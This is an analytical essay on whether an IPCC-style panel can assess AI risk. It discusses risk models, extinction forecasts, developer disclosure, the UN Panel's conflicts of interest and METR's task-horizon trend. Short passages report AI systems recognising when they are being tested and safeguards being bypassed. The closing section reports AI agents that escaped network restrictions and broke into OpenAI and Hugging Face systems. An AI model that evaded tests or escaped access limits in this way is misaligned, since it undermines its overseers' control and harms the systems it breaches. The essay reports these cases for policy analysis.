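Some researchers are trying to develop the missing method for estimating harm from an AI model's abilities. They borrow from nuclear engineers, who in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic accident into smaller events, put a probability on each, and combined them. Murray and colleagues proposed an AI version in 2025 that starts with the risk without AI, taken from historical data. Experts then judge how much a model with a given test score would raise each number behind that risk, such as how many people attempt an attack or how often a particular step succeeds.

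For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues discussed methods like this with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They considered only catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and some kinds of loss of control, but still ended up with a long list of unsolved problems.

Modellers do not agree on the basic form of a risk model. Some use trees of events and others use networks of causes, which makes it hard to compare answers when two groups model the same danger in different forms. Most models also treat the steps in a chain as independent, which is rarely right. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent and 50% of the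 time when they all succeed or fail together. Modelling these links properly is laborious, since five quantities have ten pairs that might be linked and ten quantities have 45.

Most models also describe a likely attack on a defender who never changes tactics, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other within hours. No model covers every scenario. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system, and there is no agreed test of how many scenarios are enough. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, which makes them much more useful for comparing remedies than for declaring a system safe.

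The inputs are also limited. Benchmarks show whether an AI system has an ability, but provide little evidence of how often people will use it or with what result. Reports of cyberattacks usually omit whether the attackers used AI. As AI spreads into ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to establish how common or successful attacks would be without it. Experts fill these gaps with judgement, but few people know both the field at risk and the technology. Some teams have tried using language models in place of experts, which is cheap but relies on AI to estimate its own risks.

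The most serious problem is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these AI models have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Fraud and harmful chatbot responses happen often enough for a modeller to check a forecast within a year or two, but the risks that most worry the people who want a panel have the fewest outcomes to check against.

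### Probabilities of extinction

Without a validated model, people often turn to a probability, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such numbers. They consider the ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate, and conclude that none of them works for extinction by AI.

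Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do with accidents involving similar drivers. Human extinction has no similar past cases. People have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate the frequency of larger ones by modelling how frequency falls as size increases. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns for AI are technical progress and how people govern it.

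Without such a theory, forecasters rely on their own judgement. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about extinction risks, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%.

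Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which normally help to decide between forecasters, can't do so for extinction risk. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never gives a figure below 1%, so she greatly overstates the chance of very rare events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster is better. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance and someone who says 1% could therefore both have excellent records.

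They object to using forecasts to justify public policy, but not to forecasts as an academic exercise or to companies using them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a guess does not provide.

It is a fair demand, but a government that ignores an uncertain danger has also made a choice, and that choice needs explaining too.

The argument is also weaker for events that are less rare and nearer in time. The catastrophe estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected are subjective in the same way, but they run only to late 2030. If they are right and nothing changes, one or two of the catastrophes should have happened by then, so readers will be able to judge the estimates.

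An assessor can also leave probabilities out. Because evidence on catastrophic AI risk is scarce, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes tools other than probabilities for handling uncertainty. The IPCC already has one, a scale of confidence from very low to very high that can be applied to a finding without giving a probability. In a February 2026 session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN Panel, likened the gravest AI risks to climate tipping points, where there is too little past evidence to be sure of a particular event but the possible damage still deserves policymakers' attention.

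### What climate scientists knew in 1990

Defenders of an AI panel can point out that the IPCC started work long before its science was settled. Its first report, in 1990, contained little observational evidence that humans were affecting the climate, as the IPCC (2007) acknowledged. The later findings, which Carbon Brief's *How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor* compares, grew steadily firmer, but the estimate of climate sensitivity hardly changed for decades.

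| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | Likely climate sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | Little observational evidence of a detectable influence | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2007 | The same, now very likely, for warming since the mid-twentieth century | 2–4.5°C |
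| 2013 | Human influence extremely likely to be the dominant cause | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | 2.5–4°C |

The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C comes from a 1979 report by the American meteorologist Jule Charney, who relied largely on two early climate models, one giving 2°C and the other 4°C. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (2020), by scientists who worked on the question, explains why the IPCC raised the lower end in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. By then, estimates from observed warming centred on about 2°C, while models and studies of physical processes gave higher values. Scientists took several more years to explain the difference. Meanwhile, governments negotiated the Paris Agreement with a sensitivity range as wide as in 1979.

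This is good evidence that a panel need not wait for precise answers, or even for proof that the problem has begun, but weaker evidence that it can do without a theory, because the IPCC had one from the start. Its 1990 report contained a forcing formula of the same form as the one above, with a slightly larger constant. The report also defined detection of the greenhouse effect as observed changes that agreed with detailed model predictions (IPCC). Scientists knew what to look for and were waiting for the signal to emerge from natural variation.

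AI researchers, by contrast, have plenty of observations, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but no model that predicted what they would observe. The IPCC was able to replace its cautious sentence of 1995 with the flat statement of 2021 because it had more data. More incidents will make AI researchers surer of what has happened, but without predictions to compare the incidents with, they will learn less about what comes next.

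### Scenarios and experiments

Another reply is that climate projections also depend on human choices. Nobody can derive from physics how much coal people will burn in 2060. Climate scientists therefore write scenarios of future emissions and calculate the warming for each one, so each projection is conditional on its scenario. For scenarios with moderate to high emissions, the IPCC finds that most of the uncertainty about temperature this century comes from climate sensitivity.

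An AI panel could also write scenarios, assuming, for example, that developers use ten times as much training data in 2030 or that governments restrict the release of the most capable models. Calculating the consequences would be difficult. The panel could use a scaling law to estimate a larger model's loss, with the reservations above, but not the number of successful cyberattacks. In the survey that the UN Panel cites, a shared scenario also did little to settle the dispute about productivity.

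AI researchers do have one large advantage over climate scientists, because they can experiment directly on AI systems. They can give one group of people access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how the groups do. Climate scientists have no second Earth to use as a control. To show that humans caused the recent warming, they simulated the twentieth century with natural influences only, and found that these could not explain the warming of its second half.

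Companies and outside evaluators already run such trials, called uplift studies, to learn, for instance, how much an AI model helps a novice hacker. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the figure a risk model assumed for the same step. This would test one part of the risk model even where nobody can test the whole. The trials also avoid the problem of finding people who work without AI, since the experimenter creates that group.

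Trials of AI systems have limits, only some of which are familiar in climate science. They measure current systems, and a result for this year's model may not hold for the next. They show what a participant can do in a controlled setting, but leave out the police, security teams and the possibility that an attacker will reconsider. An AI system may also recognise that someone is testing it, a problem that does not arise with climate instruments.

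These limits are tolerable for a report that looks a year ahead. Without a general theory, a panel can still describe what current systems do, cite trials of how much they help people cause harm, and measure common harms directly. The objection does hold for projections over ten or twenty years. The IPCC can tell governments roughly how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, but no panel can yet tell them how much harm would follow from a given path of AI development.

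Jackson and colleagues consider using many imperfect models together, as climate scientists do, a partial solution. Weather forecasters also combine models, but they give more weight to those with better records, and AI risk models have no records yet. Even so, models that give different estimates of a danger may still rank the same remedy as most effective, and a panel could report that. A government could use such a ranking to decide what to do first, but it would still have no figure like the 445 parts per million to write into a treaty.

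## Public climate data and company-held AI data

The IPCC can work without doing its own research because nearly everything its authors need is already public. An AI panel without a theory to work from has to rely on test scores, trials and records of harm, and the companies whose products it assesses hold much of that evidence. Critics suspect that an "IPCC for AI" would mostly summarise what developers chose to publish about themselves.

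### What climate authors can look up

The American chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii in 1958. The measurements continue today, and anyone can download them. National weather services exchange their observations through the WMO. The Argo programme has about 4,000 drifting floats that measure ocean temperature and salinity down to two kilometres, and their readings are usually available to anyone within a day.

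The output of climate models is public too. Research centres around the world, nearly all of them universities or government institutes, run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project and put the results in a shared archive in a common format. A scientist in Nairobi can compare a British model with a Japanese one without asking either team. This let outsiders find weaknesses in the models most sensitive to carbon dioxide before the IPCC's 2021 report.

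Climate scientists became this open partly under pressure. In 2009 hackers published emails from the University of East Anglia, where researchers had resisted requests for the weather-station data behind their temperature record. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted such records, and his team then rebuilt the land record from station readings. Some of their funding came from a foundation of Charles Koch, who owns oil refineries. They found about the same warming as other groups had. Outside researchers cannot redo an AI developer's safety test this way unless the developer hands over the material.

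The IPCC's rules about sources assume this openness. Authors must check the quality of any source that is not peer-reviewed and give the IPCC's staff a copy, which reviewers can ask to see. Newspapers and magazines are generally not acceptable sources, and blogs, broadcasts and results that a colleague passed on privately never are. The IPCC tightened its procedures after an embarrassing error in its 2007 report on impacts, in which the authors wrote that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. They took the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

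The same rules would exclude much of the evidence on AI. Developers often announce results in blog posts, and the UN Panel's references include posts by Google and Anthropic. Researchers also often bypass peer review because the field moves so fast. Pouget and colleagues point out that an assessment limited to peer-reviewed research would miss the most current information. The interim International AI Safety Report used unreviewed papers, but only published ones, and its writers had no way to include companies' private data.

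### What developers disclose

In 2023, industry produced 51 notable AI models and academia 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. In 2025, industry produced 87 and academia one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The survey lists 95 notable models for 2025, including five that companies and universities made together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and keeps adding older ones to its database, but nobody disputes the shift toward industry.

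This would matter less if companies published how they built their models, as climate centres do. In 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release the training code, and only four models came with open-source code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the length of training.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information that a company could make public, from its data sources to its usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7, slightly above the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The team attributes this to companies wanting to avoid the bottom of the table but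 having little incentive to reach the top.

Part of the fall reflects a harder test. The team rewrote the 100 items for 2025, adding questions about usage data and monitoring, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

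The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Most publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Assessors need to know this because a model that has memorised the answers will score well on a test even if it cannot solve similar problems.

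AI developers publish some figures on use and harm. Anthropic releases data on the kinds of work people do with its Claude models, and several companies describe misuse they have detected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million of the more than 800 million people who used it each week at the time. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in method could alter the figure a great deal. A panel that wanted to know whether the number was rising would depend on OpenAI to publish a new estimate.

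### Reliance on developers' evidence

The UN Panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model, without outside verification. The Panel writes that without the independent testing that is normal for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

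Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers, accept this point and apply it to the Panel, arguing that its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. In their view, if the Panel calls self-assessment a structural weakness, it must explain how it corrects for that weakness when it uses the results.

The Panel's references partly support the critics. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that runs its own tests and takes no payment from developers for them, though it often depends on developers for early access. The benchmark scores have closer ties to industry. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Epoch AI disclosed this only some weeks after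 it published the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, another hard test, the Panel cites the leaderboard of Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and is 49% owned by Meta.

Dependence on company data is greatest for evidence about how people use AI. The Panel reports that one in four chatbot conversations are about health or wellness, a figure from a paper by Microsoft researchers about Microsoft's own chatbot. On malicious use, it cites Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude. Probably only Anthropic could have written that account, since only it could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do.

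These cases are not equally troubling. Anyone with enough money can repeat a test on a model that is on sale, so an inflated score can come to light, but nobody outside Microsoft can recount the health conversations. Developers also have reason to prefer high scores for ability and low figures for harm, so an unflattering disclosure such as OpenAI's deserves somewhat more trust, at least as a lower bound.

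Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it weighs the origin of its evidence. It could largely do this by stating beside each figure who ran the test, who paid for it and whether anyone else could repeat it. Tucker and colleagues do not ask the Panel to exclude company evidence, which would leave it with older and less complete information.

### Conflicts of interest

Governments negotiating the resolution that created the Panel argued over how independent it should be from governments, but widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members have their main job at such companies in the United States, as Tony Oweke notes for the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

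The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that several members have commercial ties. Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a professor at Stanford. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, now directs a research laboratory.

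The Panel's report lists members by name and country but not by employer, so someone who reads only the report cannot tell that people who work or once worked for Meta, Alibaba and Sberbank helped to write it. In a passage on open models, the Panel calls Meta's Llama family "powerful" and Alibaba's Qwen "highly competitive", and lists GigaChat with a reference to Sberbank's own announcement. The passage is poor evidence of influence, because any history of open models would have to include Llama and Qwen, and the Panel also names many competitors.

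The IPCC has had industry authors too. Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist at ExxonMobil, was a lead author of its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, one of about 90 authors and review editors. A standing committee reviews IPCC authors' interests and keeps the individual disclosures confidential. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the World Health Organization, which discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of individual declarations. They want the UN Panel to follow the medicines agency's approach.

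The Panel's members are UN experts on mission, so they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The July report included none of their individual declarations of interest. Oweke sees a further weakness in the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs having to write and apply their own conflict-of-interest rules, with no guidance from the founding resolution. At the IPCC, member governments set the policy on conflicts of interest.

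The European Union chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that helps to enforce its AI Act: the panel's experts are supposed to be independent of every provider of AI systems. This shrinks the pool of candidates, because over 70% of people who gained an AI doctorate were going into industry by 2022, and fewer than 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011. The transparency index also lost one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, to industry. He took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and left the project. A colleague reviewed his contributions.

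The other dispute is about the Panel's funding. The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Tucker and colleagues object that it gives no amounts or conditions, though they say this is not evidence of capture. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by the *Guardian*, which it also funds. The disclosure was quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American news organisation. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå criticism, has also received Omidyar grants.

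On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel issued its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, the British newspaper *Byline Times* reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The article's title, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), indicates that the UN acknowledged conflicts. According to the news site Citizen Portal, a UN official had told reporters before the Assembly appointed the members that the Panel would engage with private laboratories in both directions, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

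A conflict of interest justifies precautions but does not prove that anyone acted on it. A shareholder in Anthropic would be unlikely to have ordered a report that says safety depends on developers' goodwill. But Salvaggio's complaint that the Panel plays down companies' decisions shows how influence might appear in wording that no one would notice. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee on conflicts, with rules about when members must step aside, and pooled funding so that no donor's money supports a particular output. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws a similar lesson from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries, and recommends binding rules for dealings between government and industry.

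Rules for members would not address the UN's dependence on AI companies, which McNeil (2026) describes in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, argues that the UN wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries and needs private investment, computing power and expertise to achieve this. The UN would then rely on the same companies whose dominance the Panel warns about.

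### Ways to get the data out

Defenders of a panel reply that it could obtain company data through government AI safety institutes, as the OECD article suggests, rather than directly. Such institutes already have some experience of working with companies. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, and its staff reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system they tried.

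Developers had little reason to volunteer this valuable evidence. However, the institute presented most of it as trends across models, without scores for each named model, and companies granted access voluntarily. Some tests also require more than sending a model questions. For example, researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest, but only an organisation with deep access could do this independently for a closed model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for outside checks on advanced AI while developing private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). If companies choose their own checkers, a panel that uses the results will still depend indirectly on the companies.

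Reporting schemes have produced less so far. The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for reporting on it. By that spring, twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had published answers explaining in their own words how they identify risks and secure their models. The OECD does not verify the answers, and they contain few figures that an assessor could compare across companies.

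Laws can require companies to disclose more. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the companies that signed may have been more open already, and the team finished scoring only weeks after the duties began.

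Most of the information the EU collects from AI companies goes to regulators in confidence, so a scientific panel may learn very little from it. A panel that accepted such material directly would break with the IPCC's practice of letting reviewers see the sources. Regulators could solve part of this by publishing totals, which a panel could cite as health assessors cite national statistics without seeing patients' records. California has a similar scheme, under which large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, which is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

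### ExxonMobil's projections

Climate scientists have also had to deal with companies that kept knowledge to themselves. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared the projections that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as academic and government models. But in public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was.

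ExxonMobil's silence may have helped it politically, but it did not give its scientists a lasting lead. They studied the same atmosphere as everyone else, and Jule Charney's committee published its estimate of climate sensitivity in 1979, only two years after the earliest of these projections. Outsiders can also check companies' emissions. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used measurements taken at sites and from aircraft to estimate that the US oil and gas industry was leaking about 60% more methane than the government's inventory showed.

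Outsiders can do something similar for parts of AI. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train a model even when the developer withholds it, based on the hardware, the model's design or, failing those, its test scores. The AI Index shows that reported parameter counts stayed near one trillion for three years because the leading developers stopped reporting them, while estimates of computing power kept rising. Anyone can test a model that is on sale and, if the developer has released its weights, examine its internal workings. Economists can measure employment from payroll and government records without data from developers, as in the American and Danish studies that the UN Panel cites.

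Outside researchers cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and they cannot see how people use a closed model. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot see how they use it either. Social media is a closer precedent for this problem than oil. Staff at Facebook, now Meta, studied how Instagram affected teenagers' body image, and the public learned the results in 2021 only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied the documents. Outside researchers could survey teenagers but could not match their answers to what each had seen on the app.

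Journalists and lawyers can count the court cases in which families blame a chatbot for a death. To turn that count into a rate, and to find out whether it is rising faster than use of the product, they would need to know how many people have similar conversations with chatbots, and only the developers can count them.

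## Report cycles and the speed of AI development

The IPCC takes six years or more to complete an assessment, and most of its findings are still true when governments act on them. Critics argue that the same timetable for AI would produce reports about systems that hardly anyone still uses. For example, a panel that managed to count harmful conversations with chatbots would still have to publish the figure before companies replaced those chatbots.

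### The stages of an IPCC cycle

An IPCC cycle begins when governments elect a new Bureau and ends with the Synthesis Report. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues date the sixth cycle to 2015–2023 and expect the seventh to end in 2029 or 2030.

| Milestone | Sixth cycle | Seventh cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments elect the Bureau | October 2015 | July 2023 |
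| Governments agree the outlines of the main reports | September 2017 | March 2025 |
| The Bureau appoints the authors | April 2018 | August 2025 |
| Authors of Working Group I first meet | June 2018 | December 2025 |
| Governments approve the Synthesis Report | March 2023 | 2029 or 2030 (expected) |

Planning takes up a large share of an IPCC assessment cycle. In the sixth cycle, governments needed nearly two years to agree what the main reports would cover, and choosing the authors took another seven months. Working Group I then took just over three years to produce its report. Outside experts had eight weeks to comment on its first draft in 2019. Experts and governments had three months to comment on the second in 2020, because the IPCC extended the deadline during the pandemic. Governments approved the report in August 2021, the other two working groups finished early in 2022, and the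 Synthesis Report followed about a year later. The IPCC can work faster on a narrower subject, but its special report on 1.5°C of warming still took about two and a half years.

The evidence in an IPCC report is also months old by the time the report is published. Working Group I could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, six months before its report was approved. The 2023 Synthesis Report drew on the earlier reports, so few of its sources were less than 17 months old.

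The long gap between IPCC reports does little harm, because the climate changes slowly. Between 2019 and 2025 the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from 410 to about 425 parts per million. This added 5.35 × ln(425 ÷ 410), or 0.19 watts per square metre, to the forcing of 2.16 that the IPCC had estimated for 1750 to 2019. A government still using the 2021 report would underestimate this forcing by about 8%. Climate negotiations are slow too. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years, and the first review ended in December 2023, nine months after the Synthesis Report.

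Some climate findings go out of date within a few years. In 2021, the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Piers Forster and colleagues estimated that 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2025. The figure fell partly because of emissions and partly because they had revised the estimate. They now update such figures every year, outside the IPCC. Buck and colleagues note that people often ask the IPCC for shorter and more frequent reports.

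### How METR measures the pace of AI

The UN Panel reported to the United Nations that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, an estimate that comes from METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its more than one hundred tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of each task they attempt is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.

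METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

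A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. It also leaves out a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

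In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress since 2024 has been faster. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, just under three months. The latest update, on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

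The growth over any period follows from the doubling time:

growth = 2^(period ÷ doubling time)

At seven months, six years contain about ten doublings and one year about 1.7.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1,250-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 260,000-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 25 million-fold |

At the slowest of these rates, an agent that could do a one-hour task at the start of an IPCC cycle could do a 1,250-hour task at the end, which is about seven months of full-time work. With a four-month doubling time, the final task would take a person more than a century of full-time work. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether the trend will last six years. But the objection doesn't depend on the six-year figures, because a single year is enough to make a report's description of AI agents out of date.

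The doubling time could also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. METR studied this inside Anthropic and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a panel could cite the conclusion but not check it.

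### What task length leaves out

Optimists, pessimists and chief executives have all drawn conclusions from METR's chart that METR doesn't draw. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't do every eight-hour job. METR's test tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. The people whose times METR used for comparison had no background in the project, so they worked more like new hires than experienced staff. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that are hard to score, and METR found that agents do much worse when a person judges the whole result.

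The November update tested some of these harder abilities. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the task lengths he derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because he converts his estimates from a general index of benchmark scores. If the rest were a constant error, it would matter less than it seems, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026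 than the forecasts implied. Progress in real work may therefore be slower, which would weaken the objection about report cycles.

The pace of AI progress looks robust on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Systematic errors in those times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the trend.

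However, a doubling of task length does not make half a report obsolete. After a year, the Panel's account of why chatbots flatter their users would probably need little revision. Its figures on which countries build the leading models would need updating, but the argument could stay the same. Its statements about what agents can do would need rewriting. The calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against a six-year cycle for some chapters than for others.

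### The evidence dilemma

The UN Panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma", a term the International AI Safety Report had already used in January 2025. Governments need evidence to make important decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to make them. If they act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or to address the wrong danger, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

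Governments that want to act on AI before harm occurs have little to rely on beyond trials of current systems and some extrapolated trends. Climate negotiators faced a milder version of this problem because they had a theory to rely on before the observations came in.

A slow panel is only one source of delay. Researchers have to notice a problem, study it and publish before the panel can assess their work, and legislators have to negotiate after it reports. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, the Act became law in August 2024, and developers' duties for these models began a year later. Assessing annually instead of every six years shortens one of these steps by up to five years but does not shorten the others.

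Governments could save more time by deciding in advance what they will do if a particular kind of evidence appears. Several developers have made similar commitments, based on risk thresholds they set themselves. A panel could help without prescribing policy by describing which test results or incidents would show that a given danger had arrived. This description would also stay useful longer than an account of this year's models.

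### Annual editions and Key Updates

The two AI bodies do not follow the IPCC's timetable. The International AI Safety Report appears every year, but in 2025 its team decided this was too slow and published two shorter reports, called Key Updates, between editions. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. Since the January edition, developers had used new training techniques to make models better at reasoning through problems in steps. Several had also tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their newest models would help novices make biological weapons. The second update, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

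The UN Panel published its first report four months after its members first met. Working Group I of the IPCC took 38 months for the same stage, but it had many more authors and wrote a far longer document. The United Nations presented the Panel as "designed to move with the technology", and the Panel's members plan to update the report during the year.

### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

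The first brief tested how fast the Panel could respond to an event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a person directing each step. OpenAI published its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, and the Panel released its brief 26 days later.

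The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research on how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals. In its summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to losing control. Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

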